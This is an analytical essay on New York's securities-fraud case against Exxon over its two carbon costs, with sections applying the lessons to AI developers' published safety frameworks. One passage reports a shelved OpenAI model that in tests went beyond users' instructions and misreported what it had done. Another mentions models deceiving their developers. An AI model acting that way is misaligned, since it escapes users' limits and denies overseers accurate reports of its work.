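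The concession still hurt the state, because its lawyers had spent a year writing as if there were one cost. The complaint accused Exxon of describing the proxy cost as "a unitary concept". Two weeks before the trial, the New York Attorney General's pretrial memorandum listed five phrases that Exxon had used, including "proxy cost" and "GHG cost", and said it would call them all "GHG proxy cost". This assumed what the state had to prove, that the phrases all referred to the same cost. ExxonMobil complained of "clever labels" when the state's experts did something similar.

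The state had better evidence in how Exxon's auditor and managers used the terms. Richard Auter of PricewaterhouseCoopers, who audited the company, used "proxy cost" and "GHG cost" interchangeably in a 2017 memorandum and didn't learn of any difference until at least a year later. Tom Eizember, who ran the corporate planning group for ten years, called the figure in the public forecast the "GHG cost" in a 2008 presentation. Another planning manager, Mark Shores, wrote "GHG proxy cost" for the public figure and "proxy GHG costs" for the internal one. Exxon even acknowledged in a 2014 slide for senior management what the two reports had "implied".

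Eizember testified that "GHG cost" was "a pretty generic term", which both sides could use. The state argued that if the term was generic, investors could not have known that it named something new. Ostrager reasoned that loose use of a generic term proves nothing, and that separate groups inside a large company will naturally use different words. That is a fair answer about internal papers, but it does not address *Energy and Climate*, where the hybrid term reached the public. When he quoted that passage, he left out the word "proxy", so his version reads "This GHG cost is integral". The slip hides the hybrid term and, oddly, makes the passage worse for Exxon, since it gives the name "GHG cost" to the $80 figure.

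The New York Attorney General said that every trial witness from outside the company had understood the published figures to apply to Exxon's expenses. Two of these witnesses were weak, because Natasha Lamb had campaigned against Exxon and Michael Garland of the New York City Comptroller's Office had not read the reports when they came out. The testimony of Roger Read, a Wells Fargo analyst whom the judge found credible and unbiased, is more difficult for Exxon. Read testified that he "definitely" thought Exxon applied the published costs to its expenses, and he had told clients that the company placed a proxy cost on "all its future developments". The judge acknowledged this in a footnote, but only to say that it shouldn't have changed Read's view of the shares, which addresses materiality and not what the words conveyed. Read was the closest the case had to a neutral professional reader,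 and he understood the words as the state did. However, his belief may not have come from the reports alone, since he had met Exxon to discuss the subject in May 2016.

### Settling the meaning before opening the files

The state's difficulties suggest that it is better to begin with one sentence and one audience, and to write down in ordinary words what the sentence tells that audience before looking at any internal record. The next step is to collect every other public statement that could qualify the sentence, and check whether it still means the same thing when read with them.

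The order matters because someone who has read the internal files can no longer read the published statement as an investor would. A lawyer who has seen the DataGuide knows that there are two costs, and will either find the distinction in the published text or be indignant that it is missing. An investor in 2014 had not seen the DataGuide and could do neither. Writing the meaning down early also makes it harder to change the theory halfway through, as the state did. It also helps to show the sentence to a few people from the intended audience before they know what the dispute is about. Read's testimony was valuable because he had formed his view while doing his ordinary job.

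For Exxon, the method might start with the sentence about significant projects. The audience would be a shareholder who had asked whether climate policy could strand the company's reserves. To that shareholder, the sentence means that before Exxon funds a significant project, it estimates what future climate rules will cost the project and counts that amount. This meaning does not include the $80 figure. The possible qualifiers are "where appropriate", Exxon's refusal to publish its economic bases, and a footnote saying that its carbon figures varied by country. They leave the amount unspecified, but Exxon is still claiming to make an estimate.

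The state would then have had to find significant projects for which nobody had estimated the cost of future rules. That is a narrower accusation than a "longstanding fraudulent scheme", and Exxon would still have argued that assuming no change in the law is a kind of estimate. But the state could have conceded from the start that there were two costs without weakening its case.

### Reading an AI developer's framework

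Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks. The New York State Legislature noted in the RAISE Act's findings that the major developers had made this an industry practice before any law required it. Anyone reading a framework for a lawsuit would separate the sentences that commit the company to something checkable from those that leave the matter to its discretion. This table shows the difference with invented examples.

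| Invented wording | What a reader would take it to mean | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "We test every frontier model for cyberattack ability before release." | No model goes out untested | A release with no test, or with a test dated afterwards |
| "We test models for cyberattack ability where appropriate." | The company picks which models to test | Very little, unless it tests almost none or nobody ever made the choice |
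| "We release a model only if we judge its safeguards sufficient." | Someone considered the safeguards and approved them | Records showing that nobody decided, or that the people responsible thought them inadequate |
| "Outside experts help assess our most capable models." | At least one outsider took a real part | No outsider took part; how many and how deeply is left open |
| "We may relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a similar model without it." | The company has kept a way out | Hardly anything, though a later claim that a competitor had done so could be false |

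"We judge its safeguards sufficient" is easier to test than "where appropriate", even though it looks like pure discretion, because it implies that someone made a judgment on a particular day. If someone did, there is probably an email about it. Exxon's "best assessment" was a phrase of the same kind. To attack "where appropriate", a plaintiff would need a second sentence that limits it, as the state had in "all significant proposed projects".

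Ordinary words with technical meanings could cause the same trouble as Exxon's two costs. Under the RAISE Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Suppose a developer promises safety tests "before deployment" and its own engineers then use the untested model for four months. A member of the public might well feel misled, but the developer would say it used the word as the statute does. A plaintiff would have to check whether the framework defines the word, and also read what the company wrote about internal use, which the Act requires it to cover.

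"Model" can be just as ambiguous, because a company may test one version, train it further and release the result under the same name. The Act requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new public report. A plaintiff should read that explanation before alleging that the company released an untested model.

Developers will also make more public statements than Exxon did, and some will be more specific than the framework. When a large developer summarises its risk assessments in a release report, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to fulfil its framework. If the framework only mentions outside experts but the release report describes a test that outsiders ran on the model being released, the report is the better document to sue on. The report could also defeat a claim, because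 if the company openly discloses there that it skipped an outside test, it is hard to argue that readers thought one had taken place.

The Act requires developers to be more specific about what they withhold than Exxon was. Exxon gave readers one general notice that it withheld its economics. An AI developer may redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, which weakens any claim that they assumed something about the missing part. A redaction doesn't excuse a misleading sentence that the company left in. The Attorney General may also be able to compare the redacted and full versions later, which no one could do for a figure Exxon had never mentioned.

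### Which version was in force

In June 2014, less than three months after publishing its reports, Exxon changed its internal guidance so that the two costs matched in developed countries from 2030. It did not announce the change and kept using much the same public wording, which therefore described one practice in April 2014 and a somewhat different one in July. A plaintiff who says a statement was false "from 2013 to 2016" has to prove it separately for the periods before and after the change.

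The wording of AI frameworks will also change. The New York State Legislature requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year, and to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. A plaintiff therefore needs a dated copy of every version, and has to match each act to the promise that applied on that day.

Suppose a developer's January framework promises cyberattack tests before every release. On March 3 the company releases an untested model, and on March 20 it publishes a new framework without the promise. If it decided on the change after March 3, it broke the January promise, and publishing a new version later doesn't change that. If it had already adopted the new rules internally by March 3, the stronger claim might be that it made a misleading statement, because it was still telling the public on its website that it tested every model before release. The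 company would reply that it acted in good faith, since the law gave it 30 days to publish the change.

The justification is also a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the ban on materially misleading statements covers it. If the company says it dropped a test because a better one had replaced it, but its emails show that the test was delaying a launch, the explanation may be easier to prove false than anything in the framework.

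The 30-day duty applies only to material changes, and the company makes the initial decision about which changes are material. Replacing "we will test" with "we aim to test" turns a promise into an intention. A court could well find that change material, even though the company might consider it a minor edit, and anyone comparing the versions line by line would notice it. The framework must also describe any criteria that trigger updates, so a sudden revision just before a difficult release could conflict with the company's own published criteria.

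## Showing that the company did something else

Exxon admitted that it did not charge its own projects the $80 a ton it had published, and the New York Attorney General (2019) treated this as undisputed in its post-trial brief. The state still needed Exxon's internal documents to show how wide the gap was, and it hoped they would also show that people inside the company had noticed it.

### Five dollars a ton in Alberta

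Alberta already charged for carbon in these years, but only on part of what a project emitted. Kearl is an oil-sands operation there in which Exxon had invested tens of billions of dollars. In a 2015 forecast of Kearl's cash flow, planners took a price of $24.30 a ton and applied it to 20 percent of the expected emissions:

$24.30 × 0.20 = $4.86 a ton

They kept that rate flat until 2065. On this assumption, a million tons of emissions in 2040 would cost Exxon $4.86 million, compared with $80 million at the published figure. Over the whole forecast, the difference in cost came to more than $11.5 billion.

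That total is undiscounted, so a dollar of cost in 2060 counts as much as a dollar next year. Companies discount future costs when they make decisions. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar of cost in 2040 counts for about nine cents in a decision made in 2015. The $11.5 billion shows how far apart the assumptions were, but it greatly overstates how much the higher one would have changed a decision.

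The state used internal emails to piece together how Exxon had arrived at the low rate. Exxon raised its default GHG costs for developed countries in June 2014, and planners began testing the new figures on Alberta. One manager called it a "huge change". Jason Iwanika, a planner at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary Imperial Oil, calculated that expected returns would fall by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, in one case from 12.1 to 11.4 percent. He called the difference "very material". In September 2015, staff found that the higher costs would shorten the life of Cold Lake, another oil-sands site, and employees warned of "large write-downs" to reserves.

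In October 2015 Kirsten Bannister, who coordinated the reserves estimates, wrote that corporate planning had "weighed in" and recommended using Alberta's existing rates, which would reduce the effect significantly. Iwanika asked colleagues, "just between ourselves", why they had to depart from the company's standard assumptions. The following July Dan Hoy, a planning supervisor, explained that the standard assumptions would have produced "massive GHG costs" and called the replacement an "alternate methodology".

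Exxon seems to have changed the assumption after seeing the result, which looks bad, but a planner who gets an alarming result may sensibly check the input. The default was wrong for Alberta in 2015 because it charged for every ton. The "write-downs" were also less serious than they sound, because the employees were discussing company reserves, Exxon's internal estimate of the oil it could profitably produce, not the proved reserves it reported to the SEC.

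Exxon had more trouble justifying the flat line to 2065. Ostrager answered that if Exxon built the projects and its forecasts proved wrong, the real costs would appear in its later accounts. That is true, but investors had asked whether the company was planning for stricter rules, and they would have had to wait decades to find out.

### The slide note of May 2014

The most awkward document for Exxon came from Guy Powell, who had recently become its corporate greenhouse-gas manager. In May 2014 Exxon staff prepared a presentation for the Management Committee, the company's top executives, proposing to raise the DataGuide's greenhouse-gas costs to match the public forecast. At the time, the DataGuide's figure for 2030 was $40 a ton, compared with $60 in the public forecast.

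Powell gave two reasons in the notes to a slide. The first was that a low carbon cost is cautious when a company is deciding whether to buy energy-saving equipment, because it makes the savings look small, but incautious when the company is deciding whether to build something that emits carbon. The second was that in the two reports Exxon had published in March, Powell wrote, "we have implied that we use" the public forecast's carbon cost "when evaluating investments".

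Exxon made the change on June 13, but only for developed countries and only from 2030 onwards. For other countries, Exxon had told staff to leave carbon costs out of their main forecasts. According to the New York Attorney General, it kept that instruction until June 2016, although the map in its 2014 reports showed $20 to $40 a ton for countries such as China and Mexico. Local knowledge can't explain this gap, because the instruction to leave out carbon costs came from head office.

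The state called Powell's note a key admission. Ostrager discussed the change but never mentioned the note. He wrote that no witness supported the idea that Exxon had made the change because the March reports were unclear. Powell testified that the discussion had been "philosophical". He and his predecessor, Robert Bailes, expected governments eventually to replace most climate rules with a single carbon price, which would make the two costs the same. The judge also found that Exxon had been considering the change for at least four years before the reports came out.

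That is good evidence that the reports were not the main reason for the change, but it doesn't deal with the note. People can have several reasons for a proposal, and Powell had written this reason down more than a year before New York's first subpoena. The note records one manager's view of the reports' wording, so it doesn't prove that they misled anyone. But Powell was responsible for the subject, he agreed with the state about what the reports implied, and the judge gave no reason for disregarding him.

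### Projects with no carbon cost

In 2016 Exxon approved a nearly $850 million expansion of its chemical plant in Beaumont, Texas. The company included no carbon cost for the project and, according to the state, had not forecast what the expanded plant would emit. Exxon explained that the project's emissions fell below the level at which existing law required a permit.

Beaumont was a better example than Kearl because Exxon had written in 2014 that "all significant proposed projects" included a cost of carbon, and Beaumont was a significant proposed project without one. Kearl already existed, and Exxon had counted some cost there. Exxon could have argued that zero was its best assessment of the cost in Texas, but that would have been hard to defend when nobody had estimated the plant's emissions. The state would also have had to show that the 2014 sentence still described Exxon's policy two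 years later. The state gave Beaumont one sentence in the argument of its post-trial brief, and Ostrager did not mention the plant.

The state also had promising evidence against Exxon's main defence, which was that the published proxy cost of carbon affected every project through the oil price. Tom Eizember, the former planning chief, had written in a memo that Tillerson picked the planning prices more as a "signal" to staff than as a prediction of the market. Eizember testified that he couldn't point to a specific link between the proxy cost and the oil price. Exxon's planning prices stayed flat while the proxy cost climbed to $80. To forecast demand for transport fuel, a large part of the oil market, Exxon used expected fuel-economy standards instead of the proxy cost.

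Ostrager accepted testimony that those standards were nearly always a tougher assumption than the proxy cost. He also accepted several Exxon witnesses' testimony that the proxy cost was built into the price, and he did not discuss the memo or the flat prices. A flat price doesn't prove that the proxy cost had no effect, since the forecast might have risen without it. But if a proxy cost of $80 a ton barely affected the price, Exxon's statement that the cost was "integral" to its planning was doubtful even as Exxon interpreted it.

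### Why the evidence failed

Exxon could answer the allegations about Alberta by citing the DataGuide's preference for local information. Tillerson testified that Exxon had allowed this flexibility on purpose. The judge thought it would be "manifestly inappropriate" for a court to require planners to use the defaults everywhere.

But the DataGuide was confidential, and a company can't narrow a public promise by privately allowing its staff to depart from it. Ostrager could rely on the DataGuide only because he had already found that Exxon had promised no particular figure. If he had read the public statements as the state did, the DataGuide would have shown that Exxon authorised its staff to break its promise.

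The state also depended on Exxon's employees to explain their own emails. After about fifty transcript pages of Hoy's questioning, the judge suggested to him that planners run many models and that someone in charge finally tells them which GHG costs to use. Hoy agreed, and the judge took this as a description of ordinary planning. Hoy's answer could have helped the state, because it suggests that the choice for Alberta came from above and not from a planner with local knowledge, but the state had to show why the person in charge had made that choice. The employees who testified all swore that they knew of no scheme to mislead investors, and the judge believed them.

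To measure the effect of the lower costs, the state hired Peter Boukouzis, a former oil and gas banker. He replaced the GHG cost with the published proxy cost in 27 of Exxon's economic models, which are spreadsheets that forecast a project's cash flow, and left everything else unchanged. Total projected cash flow fell by $70 billion, or 7.2 percent. After discounting, the reduction was $5 billion, or 3.9 percent.

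Exxon's lawyers seriously weakened this work in cross-examination. Of the 27 models, 24 concerned Alberta, so they were little evidence about the rest of the company. At least 19 were not models for making investment decisions, whereas Exxon's statement about significant projects applied to projects "being evaluated for investment". Boukouzis did not know whether the models he adjusted were drafts, whether Exxon had funded the projects, or whether senior managers had seen the forecasts. He admitted he did not understand some of the models, and Iwanika showed that he had mistakenly doubled and tripled some results.

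Even after his changes, the projects still had an average return of 12.7 percent. Ostrager emphasized this, but it is irrelevant to whether Exxon did what it said, because a company that promises to count a cost and leaves it out has broken its promise even if the project is still profitable.

The state would have lost even with a flawless calculation, because Boukouzis had measured how far Exxon departed from $80, and the judge did not think Exxon had promised to use $80 for expenses. The state would have done better to ask for Exxon's own forecast of Alberta's future carbon rules and compare it with the $4.86. If Exxon had no such forecast, the state could have argued that Exxon never made the "best assessment" of potential regulation described in its 2014 report.

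### Mobile Bay

The state's accounting claim was even weaker. When an asset can no longer earn back its recorded value, the company must write that value down, which accountants call an impairment. To test for impairment, the company first looks for a sign that the asset is in trouble, called a trigger. If it finds one, it compares the recorded value with the cash it still expects from the asset. If the cash falls short, it calculates the loss.

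Exxon left carbon costs out of its impairment tests in 2015 and earlier. Eli Bartov, an accounting professor who testified for the state, calculated that including them in 2015 would have forced Exxon to write down Mobile Bay, a gas field off Alabama, by $320 million to $478 million.

Bartov had assumed that something triggered an impairment test, but Exxon and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found no trigger because they expected the Mobile Bay field to keep producing cash. The field faced no actual carbon charge in 2015. When Exxon included carbon costs in 2016, the field passed the test. Exxon wrote the field down in 2017, but the auditor recorded that carbon costs were not a significant assumption. Even if Bartov was right about everything, the loss was less than 1 percent of Exxon's market value.

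Richard Auter, who worked on the audit, gave the state a partial answer when he testified that, as far as he knew, the audit firm had never analysed whether leaving out carbon costs in 2015 complied with accounting rules. But after a four-year review, the state had found evidence on only one asset in one year, and to use it, the state had to win a technical argument against the company's own auditor.

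The state could have proved the omission without proving the loss. In its 2015 annual filing, Exxon wrote that its impairment evaluations used the cost assumptions from its annual planning. Its planning manual included carbon costs, but its impairment tests did not. Before the trial, the New York Attorney General quoted the statement in the filing and argued that Exxon had acted contrary to it. Ostrager nonetheless wrote that nobody in the case claimed the annual filings were misleading, and by the end the state relied little on this argument.

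### The records inside an AI developer

An investigator who wants to know whether an AI company followed its published framework would look for these records.

| Record | What it could prove | How the Attorney General could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-test logs with dates and exact model versions | A promised test never ran, ran too late or ran on a different version | Subpoena, or a demand for documents after suing |
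| Launch approvals | Nobody made the promised decision, or someone made it before the results came in | The same |
| Exceptions and waivers | Someone knew that a rule applied and set it aside | The same |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The company knew of a failure when it published a reassuring statement | From the state's AI office, or by subpoena |
| Full versions of redacted documents | The hidden text contradicts the published text | Subpoena, within the five years for which the developer must keep them |
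| Summaries of risk from internal use | The company gave the state a different account from the one it gave the public | From the state's AI office, or by subpoena |

The RAISE Act has no subpoena clause of its own, but the Attorney General can issue subpoenas under the Martin Act and section 63(12). Schneiderman used investigatory subpoenas against Exxon. A developer could fight such subpoenas in court for years, as Exxon did.

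The office that New York created to run the RAISE Act may share incident reports and internal-risk summaries without a subpoena. But the state legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly. In most cases, someone must have died or been injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company that only skipped a test would therefore have no incident to report.

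Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A developer that made no assessment could argue that it had nothing to send. A missing summary would still be a useful lead, because the developer must explain in its framework how it assesses that risk. The five-year rule covers only what a developer removes from published documents, and the Act sets no similar period for test logs or launch approvals. An Attorney General who suspects a company should therefore tell it early to preserve those records.

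Test logs are probably the best evidence on the list, because a date and a version number leave little room for an innocent explanation. But an investigator could still repeat Boukouzis's mistake when using them. AI companies train and test many versions of a model and release only a few, so a missing test on an abandoned version proves very little. It is safer to start from the version the public received and work backwards. The investigator should also ask for the company's internal testing manual. If the manual lets staff replace one test with another, the state needs to know who approved the replacement and whether the company had told the public that it allowed replacements.

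Employees can point investigators to the right files. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of SB 53, including a misleading statement or a breach of the framework. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. Contractors do not get this protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Large developers must also update their boards every quarter on reports made through the internal channel and the company's response. Those updates could show when the directors learned of a problem.

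### Skipped steps and worried staff

Much of the state's most quotable evidence against Exxon consisted of planners' reactions. Phrases such as "massive GHG costs" and "just between ourselves" made the planners sound uneasy, but they didn't show that Exxon had broken a promise. The zero at Beaumont was less quotable but more useful as evidence.

Employees' fears about an AI company's models don't show that the company broke its framework. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies doubt that the most powerful internal models can ever be released safely. That is a serious warning about the technology, but a company that keeps a worrying model unreleased may be doing exactly what it promised.

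The fears would matter more if staff were already using such a model widely inside the company. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. An investigator who found one of these employees should ask which version people were using, when they started, what review the framework required and who approved it. If nobody approved it, the investigator has evidence that the company skipped a step, and the employee's opinion of the model hardly matters. The employee would be safer giving those answers to a government agency than to a reporter, because SB 53 does not expressly protect disclosures to the public.

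OpenAI's decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shows how it can look from outside when a company follows its procedure. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that, in the tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model.

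OpenAI's staff had concerns about the model, and the company tested it and acted on the results. On these facts, the episode would help OpenAI in court. It also suggests which records exist. A company that says a model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), presumably has a standard and a result to compare with it. If OpenAI later released a model with similar results, an investigator would ask for both sets of results and why the company had decided differently.

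An employee's doubts can prove a breach when the company promised to rely on that employee's judgment. Suppose a company's framework requires the head of safety to find the safeguards adequate before any launch. If the head of safety wrote the night before a launch that the safeguards were inadequate, and the company launched anyway, that message would come close to proving a breach by itself. The same message from an engineer on another team would show only that people disagreed. Powell's note fell between these cases, because he was in charge of the subject at Exxon but was commenting on reports that Tillerson had approved.

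## Showing that the difference mattered

Before the first witness testified, Ostrager asked Exxon's lawyer, Theodore Wells, whether the company would have violated the Martin Act if its disclosures had confused investors about its two carbon costs. Wells said it would not. He argued that confusing investors was different from misleading them, and that the confusion would not be material in any case, according to a transcript that the New York Attorney General (2020) later sent to a federal appeals court. Exxon could therefore win the trial even if the court rejected its account of what its reports meant.

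### The test of materiality

The test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders were told before voting on a corporate sale. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact left out of such a statement is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders, when choosing how to vote, would have thought it important. The fact need not be important enough to change the vote. A shareholder might learn that a director had skipped half the board's meetings, think it over and still vote for the director. The absences would be material because they would have had "actual significance" in the shareholder's deliberations. Judges also phrase the test as whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

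The New York Court of Appeals adopted this test for the Martin Act in *State v. Rachmani Corp* (1988). The sponsors of a 328-unit apartment building in Manhattan were converting it into a cooperative, whose residents would own shares in it. If 35 percent of the tenants agreed to buy by July 6, 1980, those who did not buy could face eviction when their leases ended. July 6 was also the last day tenants could buy at a discount. On July 3 the selling agent told them, truthfully, that 35 percent had agreed to buy. It did not mention that the mortgage lender separately required the sale of 132 apartments by the following June, or that only 96 had sold so far.

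The trial judge found that many tenants had bought because they took the letter to mean that the plan had met all its conditions. The Court of Appeals ruled against the state anyway. The original offering plan had described the lender's condition, and the court presumed that a reasonable tenant knew what was in the plan. The sponsors had almost a year left to meet the condition, could sell to outsiders as well as tenants, and would have to refund buyers if the plan failed. The missing fact had little bearing on the choice of a tenant who wanted to stay and could afford to buy.

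A court judges materiality by how a hypothetical reasonable reader would react. It can therefore find that an omission was immaterial even though it influenced real people, or that a misstatement was material even if no one complained.

### How the judge applied it

Ostrager quoted a broad form of the test, in which the shareholder is deciding "how to act". But when he applied it, he mostly considered whether Exxon's statements would have affected a decision to invest.

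The judge thought the difference would not have mattered to investors, partly because the costs were so remote. He wrote that no reasonable investor would act on speculative costs "20+ or 30+ years in the future". That exaggerates the distance. For someone investing between 2013 and 2016, 2030 was 14 to 17 years away and 2040 was 24 to 27. Shareholders had also asked specifically about the distant future. The state argued that because nobody knows what governments will charge for carbon in 2040, investors need to know what a company is assuming. Even though they can't check the forecast, knowing the assumption lets them judge whether managers are planning cautiously.

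In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had already addressed when uncertain events are material. Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although its officers had been discussing a merger with another company. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. Basic's lawyers argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure, because earlier talks may collapse. The Court rejected that rule and told judges to weigh the probability that the event will happen against how large it would be for the company.

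Under *Basic*, an event can be material even if it is distant and uncertain. Ostrager did not weigh the probability of stricter carbon rules against their cost, and the state did not cite *Basic* in its post-trial brief. The state might have lost even with that weighing, because its expert, Peter Boukouzis, treated the higher carbon price as certain when he calculated a 3.9 percent fall in discounted cash flow. An investor who gave that price a 50 percent chance would have expected a fall of about 2 percent.

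Ostrager's next reason is harder to defend. He reasoned that Exxon's internal models could not have altered the total mix of information because investors never saw them. But the test requires a court to ask whether a reasonable investor would have cared about the hidden fact if the company had disclosed it. If secrecy made a fact immaterial, a company could defeat any claim of concealment by showing that it had kept the fact hidden. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the need for secrecy "simply inapposite" to materiality. That need may excuse a company for keeping quiet, but it has no bearing on how important the fact is to investors. Exxon had good commercial reasons to withhold its project economics, but those reasons did not make an inaccurate description of those economics immaterial.

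A better version of the judge's point is that investors had too little of Exxon's project data to calculate what any project was worth, even if they had learned one more assumption. That matters much less to an investor who wants to know whether managers take a risk seriously than to one who is building a financial model.

Exxon also had evidence from its finance expert, Marc Zenner, who reviewed analysts' reports on the company and found that virtually none mentioned proxy costs, GHG costs or the lawsuit. The New York Attorney General replied that materiality depends on context, not on a count of reports. Several of the firms in Zenner's sample, including Société Générale and Wells Fargo, had listed climate among the risks facing Exxon. The Attorney General also produced a June 2014 email in which David Rosenthal, Exxon's head of investor relations, wrote that "real investors" cared about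 the company's climate disclosures. He reported that two Goldman Sachs analysts had praised the new reports, and that everyone his team had talked to said such efforts improved Exxon's reputation. Ostrager, who concluded that the investment community had "essentially ignored" the reports, did not mention the email.

Much of the state's evidence was about whether climate risk mattered to investors in general. Seventy-two institutional investors had signed the 2013 Ceres letter asking how carbon pricing might affect reserves Exxon had not yet produced. Morgan Stanley, State Street and Vanguard had all called for companies to disclose how they managed climate risk. This is good evidence that investors cared about climate regulation, and it casts serious doubt on Exxon's claim that nobody was interested in two long reports edited by its own chief executive. But the state had to show that investors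 would have cared about a narrower fact, that Exxon was assuming under $5 a ton for its emissions in Alberta while publishing a figure of $80. A judge could accept everything the fund managers had said about climate risk and still doubt that this difference mattered to investors.

The most helpful evidence would have been testimony from investors who said that the difference had misled them. The state had promised to call such investors but called none. The law did not require their testimony, but after the promise their absence looked like a failure of proof, and the judge mentioned it repeatedly. The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors, thought the outcome depended on the particular facts but took it as a sign of how hard it is to prove that investors were misled.

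### Lamb, Garland and Read

The state relied instead on three people from outside Exxon. Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital gave the most direct evidence on materiality, testifying that it would have been "very material" to know that Exxon used the published cost only to forecast demand. Her proposal had been about whether Exxon should keep investing in expensive, carbon-heavy oil, and a low carbon cost makes such projects look safer. She also said nobody at Exxon had told her about a second set of costs.

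Ostrager found Lamb "manifestly biased". She did not invest in Exxon or recommend its shares, and in 2016 she had written that its "day of reckoning is fast approaching". She had also co-written an article accusing the company of funding groups that denied climate change. These are fair reasons to discount her opinion of what was material. But they don't change the fact that she gave up a shareholder vote in return for a report, and a reasonable shareholder making that bargain would want accurate information.

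The timing limits how much this helps the state. Lamb agreed to withdraw her proposal before Exxon published the reports, so they cannot have persuaded her. Only Exxon's earlier statements could have persuaded her, such as the December 2013 slides with their "GHG proxy cost". The reports would matter to a later decision, such as whether to file another proposal the following year.

Michael Garland spoke for New York City's five public pension funds, whose shares his team at the City Comptroller's Office votes. The funds had more than $200 billion in assets, including about $1 billion of Exxon stock. They held over 80 percent of their American shares through index strategies, which means buying the whole market instead of choosing companies, so they could not easily sell a company's stock if they disliked how it was run. They also had to think far ahead, because someone the city hires today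 may work for thirty years and then draw a pension for thirty or forty more.

Garland testified that Exxon's use of a carbon cost was a "source of comfort" and that he had a "vivid memory" of a map of carbon costs that Exxon showed shareholders at a December 2014 meeting. Ostrager noted in a footnote that Garland remembered nothing about the December 2013 meeting, had not read the two reports when they came out and made no investment decisions for the city. "It is unclear why he was asked to testify in this case," he wrote. The footnote does not mention the 2014 meeting, which Garland did remember.

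The judge's puzzlement makes sense if only buying and selling count. But Garland's job was voting shares, so he was the obvious person to call if voting counts too. He was still a weak witness. His feeling comforted did not show that he had deliberated, and the state's post-trial brief did not identify any vote that his office had cast, or considered casting, because of what Exxon said about carbon costs.

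Both sides relied on the third witness, Roger Read ("Rodger Reed" in the opinion), who covered Exxon and seventeen other oil companies for Wells Fargo. The state played extracts from his videotaped deposition, and Exxon chose its own extracts.

Exxon argued that Read's example showed the reports were unimportant, and the judge agreed. Read read them about a year late and did not recall learning anything new. He never cited them in his research or issued a flash comment, the short note that analysts send to clients when something significant happens. He rated the shares "outperform" throughout, although he lowered his target price because of the bad publicity when the SEC's investigation became public in 2016. New York's investigation did not lead him to change the target.

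The state emphasised what Read believed about Exxon and why he thought it mattered. In May 2016, for the first time he could recall, he included a section on greenhouse gases and stranded investments in his research on the company. He said investors had been asking him about these topics, and not only those who specialise in environmental and social issues. He told clients that Exxon was "ahead of the curve" on climate risk, partly because of its carbon cost. When a lawyer asked whether it was important for him to know that a company was allowing for climate rules in its demand forecasts and expenses, he answered, "On the expense side, yes, because that's controllable." He added that investors would also want to know this as one part of valuing the company.

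His testimony was a little less definite than the state made it sound. He did not recall whether he had been thinking about demand or about Exxon's internal costs, "but definitely internally". Still, he had written that the carbon cost encouraged Exxon to cut emissions from its future projects, which makes sense only if Exxon charged the cost to those projects.

The two accounts are more compatible than either side acknowledged. In May 2016, Read valued Exxon at about $95 a share, which was 20 times the $4.76 a share he forecast it would earn in 2018. That calculation did not include an assumption about carbon costs in 2040, however important Read thought it was. He could have chosen a lower multiple for a company with more long-term risk, but nothing in his research suggests that the carbon cost would have led him to do so.

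It is also unsurprising that Read learned nothing new from the reports, since an analyst who already believed that Exxon applied the published cost to its projects would have seen them as confirmation. To test materiality, one would have to tell him the truth and see how he reacted. The state's lawyer asked Read whether Exxon's private information was consistent with its public statements, and he answered that he could not comment on something he knew nothing about. It would have been more useful to ask what he would have written in May 2016 if he had known that the cost in Alberta was under $5. Exxon could reply that Read had since heard the state's accusations and had not cut his target, although an accusation is weaker information than an established fact.

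### The Attorney General's criticism

In its January 2020 letter to the federal appeals court, the New York Attorney General accused Ostrager of two errors of law. He had treated decisions to buy or sell shares as the only ones that count, and he had discounted statements because they did not seem to have changed what investors did in the near term. The office argued that the second error amounted to requiring reliance, which is not part of a Martin Act claim. It said both errors had kept him from seeing the value of Read's and Garland's evidence.

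*Rachmani* supports the first criticism. The standard that the New York Court of Appeals adopted is about a shareholder deciding how to vote. Exxon could point out that the court judged the omission in that case by its effect on a purchase, but the court did so because the tenants were deciding whether to buy. By the same reasoning, a court should judge statements made in answer to shareholder proposals by their effect on the choices shareholders face, such as whether to file, withdraw or vote for a proposal.

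The state had already given Ostrager a precedent close to these facts. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered International Paper's response to a shareholder proposal on environmental principles. The company had claimed that it was already handling environmental matters appropriately. As the New York Attorney General described the decision, the court held that this was materially misleading because of the company's poor record, although no one claimed that the statement had moved the share price.

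The complaint about reliance is weaker. Ostrager correctly stated that the state did not have to prove it, and a judge may infer what a reasonable investor would have done from how real investors behaved. If hundreds of professionals see a statement and none reacts, that is evidence that the statement did not matter. But Ostrager was wrong to treat their lack of reaction as nearly conclusive. Most investors did not know that Exxon's internal costs were lower, so their failure to react to the reports is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the truth.

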